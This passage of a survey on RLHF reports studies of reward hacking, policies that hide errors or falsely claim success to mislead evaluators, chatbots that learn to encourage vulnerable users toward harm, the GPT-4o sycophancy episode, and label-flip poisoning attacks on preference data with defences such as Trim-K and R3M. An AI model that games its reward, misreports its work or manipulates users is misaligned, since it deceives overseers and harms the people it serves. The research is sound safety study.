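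Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects trained policies. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

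They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning,

true quality = d × (α − β log d)

where quality is measured relative to the starting policy. The number α describes how much quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. For best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the formula is d × (α − βd). Both curves rise and then fall.

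Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and the reward model's score rises by 1 for each unit of distance. Gao and colleagues found that scores eventually grew roughly linearly with distance.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

Answer quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7. By a distance of 8, the score is nearly three times what it was when quality peaked, but the answers are worse than before training. Developers who watched only the score would think training was going well.

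Random errors alone wouldn't cause this fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 above average then has an expected quality 2 above average, and one that scores 8 above average has an expected quality 4 above average. Expected quality rises only half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as answers become less like the training data, as in the example about length. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the fall they observed.

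DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Whether more data, penalties or ensembles help

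In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons led to better policies and less overoptimisation. Zhang and colleagues cite this result the wrong way round. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

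More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of quality. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that

quality gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the experiments, they increased M from 600 to 300,000, and the highest quality they could reach rose almost in line with √(log M). That quantity grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range. The formula also suggests how far developers should let a policy drift. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in KL divergence of only about 2.3. Aouad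 and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so they haven't shown that it holds when developers train a policy with reinforcement learning.

The drift penalty may do less than developers hope. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the policy was no better than one that reached the same distance without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the example, a penalty that held the policy at a distance of 3 would prevent the later fall, but developers would need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score to know that 3 is the right place to stop.

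They can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k equal rounds adds βd × log k to the final quality. In the example, reaching a distance of 4 in four rounds would give a quality of 4.00 instead of 1.23. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The formula can't hold for very short rounds, because quality would then increase without limit as k grows.

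An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores greatly reduced overoptimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining (the early training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in later training, but even separately pretrained members shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models, one of which was the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but training still collapsed at a late stage.

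Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement barely correlated with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but correlated strongly and negatively with it among their adversary's answers (−0.70). The penalty may therefore add noise while the policy writes ordinary answers, and become useful only once the policy starts to exploit the reward models' errors.

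### Whether anyone would notice

One objection to the nonsense experiment is that it shows nothing dangerous. Any reader would see that something was wrong with such text, and a chatbot in training would be very unlikely to write it.

The second part of this objection is strong. If a starting policy gave each of 2,048 nonsense tokens a one-in-ten chance, which is generous, the whole text would have a probability of one in 10^2048. On the Llama-based reward model, the shuffled nonsense scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. With a drift penalty of τ = 1, that advantage would multiply the nonsense's probability relative to a good answer by about 260 billion, and with τ = 0.1 by about 10^114. The policy would still never write it. Zhang and colleagues reached such text because they changed the tokens after the attack model had written them and used no drift penalty.

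Their result is more worrying where nobody reads the text. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to select training data and moderate a chatbot's answers. Someone who can submit text to such a system could give it wrongly scored text directly, without needing a policy to generate it.

For training, the errors that matter are those a policy is likely to come across. Lyu and colleagues measure this with what they call exposure:

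exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts half the time is rewarded about five times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3 per cent of answers is rewarded less than once per step on average, even if the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time.

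The small policy they studied almost never wrote empty answers on its own, with only 19 of its 174,760 answers matching any of the 14 patterns. It didn't learn to exploit the judge in three runs that started without extra examples of these patterns, so the researchers added examples to its earlier training in the other 33 runs. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs.

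All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem, so an empty answer that the judge accepts scores further above the rest when most real attempts fail. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to its safety. The policy exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge graded 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, and exploited another that graded 93.3 per cent correctly in only one run.

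Subtler errors than rewarding nonsense can come up often, because policies already write long, confident or heavily formatted answers. When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times as long as was best for quality, the answers in one test were often good apart from minor quirks such as too much formatting. But when people compared pairs of answers from such policies, they disagreed with the reward model's choice in roughly a fifth of cases. Another model might not catch the bad answers that their adversary found. Against one reward model, people judged the adversary's answer worse 83 per cent of the time, while Llama 405B, a much larger language model, did so only 24 per cent of the time.

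People can miss errors too, particularly when training has made an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues had an obvious warning because their policy's answers suddenly became very short. Developers get no such warning when a chatbot's answers become slightly longer and more confident each week.

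## Feedback distorted by the system being trained

A reward model can predict people's approval correctly and still train a policy badly, because people sometimes approve of things they would reject if they knew more. For example, a traveller might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that reports a successful booking because the traveller doesn't know the booking failed. The vote is sincere, and a reward model that learns from it will correctly predict that other travellers would vote the same way.

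Distorted feedback is a different problem from overoptimisation against a reward model's own mistakes. Developers can tell the two apart by showing a bad answer with a high score to new annotators. If the annotators reject it, as any reader would reject the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers, the reward model has misjudged their preferences, and developers can retrain it on their verdicts. If the annotators approve of it, the reward model has predicted their preferences correctly, and more comparisons will only make it more confident in those predictions. Training can then favour answers that give people false beliefs over answers that help them.

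### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who see some of what an agent did and guess the rest. The evaluators compare their estimates of how well things went, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise, while the learner assumes that they saw everything. RLHF then trains the agent to maximise the evaluators' estimate instead of the true value. The estimate can be wrong in either direction:

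overestimation = max(0, estimate − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − estimate)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a policy that has the highest true value, its value is overestimated more on average and its average estimated value is higher. It shows overjustification if, in the same comparison, its value is underestimated less on average but its true value is lower, so it gives up something of value to avoid looking bad. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

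In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent never tried to install it or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and hiding an error makes the outcome worse by 1.

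| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Both installations | 11 |
| CUDA not attempted | 1 | Drivers only | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | −4 | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only | 0.4 |

The estimate of 0.4 is the average of 1 and −5, weighted at 90 and 10 per cent. When the evaluator compares the two failures, the gap of 4.4 means they prefer the hidden one about 99 per cent of the time, although it is the worse outcome.

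If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that reports errors has an average true value of 3.5, and the evaluator also estimates it at 3.5. An agent that hides errors has a true value of 3, but the evaluator estimates it at 5.7, so RLHF selects it. RLHF would select the first agent only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent whenever CUDA didn't appear in the log.

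Greater suspicion can cause overjustification, as another of the paper's examples shows. An agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for it. By default the log doesn't mention NumPy if the installation succeeds. The agent can produce a detailed log instead, which the user would rather not read. Suppose installing both is worth 6, Python alone is worth 1, a failed attempt at NumPy brings the total to 0, and the detailed log subtracts 1. If NumPy has an even chance of installing, the best policy is to try it with the default log, which is worth 3 on average.

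If a log doesn't mention NumPy and an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is installed, the evaluator values that log at 1.5. The estimated value is then 0.75 for the default policy and 2.5 for the detailed log, so RLHF favours the detailed log. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90 per cent values the same log at 5.5. RLHF then selects an agent that stops after installing Python, because it gets credit for NumPy without risking a visible failure.

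Suppose the same events always produce the same log and RLHF has unlimited data. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF then selects a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that RLHF would not select. The argument also applies to DPO, but it depends on evaluators not knowing how the agent behaves. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make the right estimate on average, even without seeing a log.

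### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to solve programming problems. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other to people's general preferences among chatbot responses. They lacked enough human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They chose simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

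New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, false approval is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

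| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approval, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

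The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests.

Evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, answers became more accurate and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The programming reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). It was therefore a fairly good model of approval, and training with it increased approval without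 improving the programs.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so the only tricks it can learn are ones that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

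In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim success, an instance of deceptive inflation in a language model. In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use or theft. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

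A simplified calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose the 98 per cent approve only of sound advice and the 2 per cent only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, and giving everyone encouragement gets 2 per cent. The system can reach 100 per cent only by telling the groups apart and giving each the response it approves of. The majority's feedback doesn't discourage this, because it comes from conversations with different people. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that no attacker planted, with signs of vulnerability as the trigger.

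Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. It had become harmful only in kinds of conversation that these tests don't include.

The behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the users in every experiment were other language models instructed to reward particular things. The study therefore shows that a model can find and exploit a vulnerable minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their settings, in which a harmful choice always leads to a good experience, is unrealistic.

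### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected real users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

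OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

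A small change in the weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main signal gives the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.2 and 1.0. If votes have a weight of 20 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.68. At 40 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.76. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or measured how much each change contributed, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

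OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and safety, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal and couldn't show that the approval was misplaced.

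The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

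OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from the week of the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

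### What later studies add

Research since then has concentrated on sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) review this work in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, including a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues which found that models giving advice protect users' self-image far more than people do. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested two small models from 2025. When the user first stated an opinion, SmolLM3-3B changed 23 per cent of its answers to true-or-false questions, and Qwen3-4B changed 10 per cent.

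These results show that newer models still give in to users, but they don't compare evaluators' accuracy before and after training, as Wen and colleagues' experiment did. The 2024 figures may not hold for today's much more capable models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on questions of the same difficulty, but it may defend its remaining mistakes more persuasively, and people now give models tasks that are much harder to check.

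### Showing evaluators more

Letting evaluators see what the policy did can remove the incentive to mislead them. If the traveller could see that the booking tool had returned an error, the chatbot would gain nothing by claiming success. More material would not have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who already had the whole passage or program but lacked the time to examine it. Because full examination takes a lot of resources, Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which evaluators examine a few cases fully and many others only partly.

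If evaluators can't see everything, developers can try to correct for the evaluators' beliefs. In the CUDA example, a learner given the evaluator's 10 per cent suspicion could account for it when interpreting the comparisons. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The corrected version chose the right policy in three of them, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

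Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs failed in a case where the agent could hide errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with error messages turned off fits the comparisons perfectly, and more comparisons can't rule it out. It leads to an agent that hides its failures. Some of the reward functions that fit the feedback can even produce worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs.

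The method tolerates small errors in what it assumes evaluators believe, provided the comparisons determine the value of every outcome. Developers would still have to know what each evaluator concludes from each observation, and people draw different conclusions from the same log.

### AI help for evaluators

Another language model can check an answer faster than a person can. Wen and colleagues list several forms of help researchers have tried, such as writing test cases, criticising answers and debating them, but point out that most studies hadn't tested these on errors that mislead people.

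In a related approach, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever the user's vote. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the conversations about temptations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm.

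A checker that reads the model's reasoning may not do better. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Methods that examine a model's internal activity also have limits. Wen and colleagues tried one that could identify flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

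### Waiting for the consequences

People often discover only later that an answer was bad. Immediate feedback depends partly on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after the outcome is known, or after a language model has simulated it. The simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said, so false promises can't improve the simulated outcome, and the chatbot has no incentive to make them even if the simulator is inaccurate.

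Researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, using a larger model to play the customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had learned something about the purchase. Then 200 real people were told to find a product with a particular feature, and each shopped with one of the two assistants. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

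| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants, even though the first assistant's customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

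The method works only when the outcome exposes the mistake. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so a delayed rating couldn't reveal that an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking chatbot that discouraged travel could pass such a test. Someone who accepts a false answer about a long passage may never learn the truth. Someone whose views a chatbot has changed may stay satisfied for years, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many steps.

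### Training against flattery with a truth serum

Mytsyk and colleagues remove human approval from the reward altogether. They use the Bayesian truth serum, a form of peer prediction that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. The model answers one question 64 times and predicts, with each answer, how common each response will be. An answer earns

log(actual share of that answer / predicted share)

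plus a score for the accuracy of its prediction. Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. If 75 per cent of the model's answers disagree with the user and the typical prediction was 60 per cent, disagreeing earns 0.22. Agreeing earns −0.47, because only 25 per cent agreed when the prediction was 40. Training then makes disagreement more likely, although nobody has told the model which answer is correct.

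On SmolLM3-3B, this training cut the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23 to 4 per cent and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 per cent. On three of the other four models tested, the share hardly changed. A simpler method that used correct answers cut the share of changed answers to 1 per cent, with about one-eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore of most interest where developers have no correct answers to train on.

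The reward can also favor sycophancy. If most answers give in to the user but were predicted to resist, giving in is more common than predicted and earns a higher reward. The prediction score should correct this as training continues, and in four of five runs sycophancy did rise before it fell. Without the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. The prediction score alone worked almost as well as the full reward, and the researchers can't explain why.

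Even when it works, the method favours the model's existing beliefs, so a model with a false belief would learn to defend it against users who are right. All the tests used questions with two possible answers, and the method wouldn't apply directly to open-ended advice like that in the GPT-4o episode. It also gives a traveller no way to find out that the booking failed.

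## Defences for training on corrupted feedback

Developers who suspect that some labels are false usually can't tell which ones. Suppose 100 people compared answers A and B, and the dataset records 70 votes for A. If at most 20 labels are false, at least 50 people chose A, so B can't have won. If 21 may be false, the real vote could have been 49 to 51, and no analysis of the votes can show which answer people preferred. Most guarantees for training on corrupted feedback therefore assume an upper limit on the number of corruptions. Developers have to supply this limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds it.

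Defences reduce accuracy when all annotators are honest. For example, taking the median of annotators' reports stops them from gaining by exaggerating, but it also ignores how strongly honest annotators feel. A fair test of a defence therefore includes both honest data and an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Removing the comparisons that could matter most

Yang, Xu and Lai, who designed the attack that steers DPO towards a chosen policy, propose a defence called Trim-K Robust-DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It scores each comparison by how much its label could affect training, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to work out which labels are false. Like the attack, it relies on the fact that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount when the policy is log-linear,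 so developers can calculate the scores before training. Each score is τ times the length of the difference between the two answers' features. It doesn't depend on which answer won, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change it.

In the earlier example, with 60 pairs of answers that differ by 1 unit of formality and 20 that differ by 2, honest labels give formality a weight of 0.62. An attacker could make that weight negative by flipping 11 labels, ten of them on pairs that differ by 2. Suppose the developers set K to 20 and remove all the pairs that differ by 2. If every label is honest, the other 60 pairs give a weight of 0.85, so the defence causes an error of 0.23. If the attacker has flipped the 11 labels, only one flipped label remains, and the weight is 0.77.

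An attacker who knew about the trimming would flip labels only among the 60 pairs that remain, and 13 flips there would make the weight negative. In this example, the defence raises the number of labels the attacker must flip from 11 to 13.

Yang, Xu and Lai split the error in the same way. Compared with ordinary DPO on honest data,

error in the gradient ≤ clean bias + K × s / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons and s is the highest score among those that remain. The clean bias is the error that trimming causes when all the labels are honest, and the other term covers the flips that survive. They prove that the clean bias is at most 4τK/N (the paper writes β for τ). If τ is 0.1 and the developers remove 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that is 4 × 0.1 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.004. No score can exceed 2τ, or 0.2, so the surviving flips add at most another 0.002.

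However, 100 flips could shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most 100 × 0.2 / 10,000, which is also 0.002. The limit for the defended method is therefore three times the limit for ordinary DPO. More precise versions of these limits have the same problem, because the limit on clean bias already includes the total score of the removed comparisons, which is the most that K flips could shift the gradient of ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help in practice if the real clean bias is well below its limit, as it will be when the removed comparisons express much the same preferences as the rest.

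A small error in the gradient can also move the policy a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Yang, Xu and Lai therefore test a version that penalises moving the policy's weights away from their starting values. The penalty limits the damage from an attack, but it also limits how much the policy learns when the labels are uncorrupted.

Another version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the K with the highest scores. In the main experiment, the comparison with the highest score had 9 per cent of the normal weight, and the weights rose to almost 100 per cent at the cutoff.

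### Which attacks trimming stops

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The attacks flipped 48,000 of the labels (30 per cent). Yang, Xu and Lai describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table shows the KL divergence between each method's policy and the policy that ordinary DPO learned from uncorrupted labels, so lower figures are better. The defences were given the true number of flipped labels.

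| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Weight penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with weight penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
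| WDPO, designed for changing populations | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that it removes. It did worse than no defence against the targeted attack, which chose flips to push the policy towards a particular target. In that case, Trim-K removed 20,232 of the flipped labels, but also 27,768 unflipped ones with high scores.

Correcting for random noise was the best defence against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being false, but a deliberate attacker doesn't flip labels at random. Developers who test a defence only on random flips could choose one that makes a deliberate attack more damaging. WDPO was the best defence against the targeted attack, but its results were almost the same with and without an attack, so it may simply learn less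 from the labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. They used a simpler measure of divergence, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the first table.

| Dataset | Share flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Weight penalty alone | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
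| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

The weight penalty provided nearly all of the protection against the larger attack, and trimming added little. Under the smaller attack, which is more plausible, the penalty did more harm than the attack itself.

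Guessing K wrongly matters most for trimming alone. With honest data and K set to 48,000, the divergence in the main experiment was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In another test, with 20 per cent of the labels false, the researchers varied K from 0 to 32 per cent of the data, and trimming alone generally did worse as it removed more. On HH-RLHF, its divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32 per cent. With the penalty, the divergence stayed at about 0.063 or 0.064. When the researchers used a validation set to choose K for trimming alone, they got a K of zero in eight of nine runs. Real developers couldn't choose K this way, because the validation compared each policy with one trained on honest labels.

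None of these attackers adapted to the defence, though they easily could have, because anyone with the dataset and the feature encoder can work out which comparisons Trim-K will remove. The guarantee still covers an attacker who does this, but only for log-linear policies. The policies in these experiments chose among given answers using 384 fixed features, so the results don't show how trimming would affect a language model.

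### Treating false labels as outliers

Developers can also keep every comparison and let the reward model discount labels that it can't explain. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction δ. Their method, R3M, minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ) + λ × |δ|

added up over all comparisons. Training can account for a surprising label by increasing its δ instead of changing the rewards, but a larger δ adds to the loss. Most corrections therefore stay at zero if λ is high enough.

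Suppose λ is 0.5 and the rejected answer scores 3 points more than the chosen one. In ordinary training, this label would push the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down with a force of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. In R3M, δ rises to 3 and the force falls to 0.5. If the model already agrees with a label, δ is zero and the force is the same as in ordinary training.

With the same setting, the vote of 70 to 30 gives a reward gap of 1.30 instead of 0.85, so the model predicts that 79 per cent of people prefer A. R3M treats the 30 people who chose B as partly mistaken. This may improve the model if they were careless, but if they include the annotator who sincerely prefers tactful answers, it reduces her influence. Giving the minority less weight does not help the attacker, but 21 flips are still enough to reverse the ranking, because they put the honest labels for A in the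 minority and R3M then gives those labels less weight instead.

Bukharin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared reward error that includes a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of false labels and n is the total. This term shrinks as honest data accumulate if an attacker can supply only 100 false labels, but not if 1 per cent of labels are always false. In their 2024 work on offline RLHF, which learns from a fixed dataset, Mandal and colleagues instead assume that a fixed share of the comparisons is corrupt. Their method therefore chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

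R3M outperformed ordinary reward learning in nearly every test on three simulated robots, but the robots sometimes still performed poorly. In the hardest test, the researchers flipped labels on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality. At the highest rate of flipping, one robot achieved 21 per cent of the ideal reward with R3M and 9 per cent without it.

The researchers also combined R3M with DPO to train Llama 2 7B on two datasets of human comparisons, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The share of answers that beat the starting model's rose from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent for dialogue, and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent for summaries. R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels, and Claude's choices matched those labels less often than the rest. The researchers created false labels in these datasets by flipping labels at random,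 so the tests don't show how well R3M would protect a language model from a deliberate attacker.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested another method that, like R3M, gives less weight to labels the model considers improbable. Under their targeted attack, its divergence was 1.066, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. If enough false labels support each other, the model can learn to predict them and start to assign low probability to honest labels. R3M could fail for the same reason.

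### Labels that arrive during training

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers online learning with an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it. The earlier defence for online RLHF relied on asking about the same behaviour many times, but the learner in this setting gets only one comparison per round.

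Their method gives less weight to a comparison if the learner knows little about the features involved, because a false label has the most influence there. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the attacker can't use the current label to increase it. If d is the number of features, T the number of rounds and C the number of flips, then, ignoring constants and smaller terms,

total loss ≤ (d/κ) × [√(T/α) + C/α]

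The number κ is the lowest slope of the preference curve, so the guarantee weakens when comparisons can be lopsided. The number α is the share of worst outcomes whose average the policy maximises. An α of 1 gives the ordinary average, and an α of 0.01 gives the average of the worst 1 per cent.

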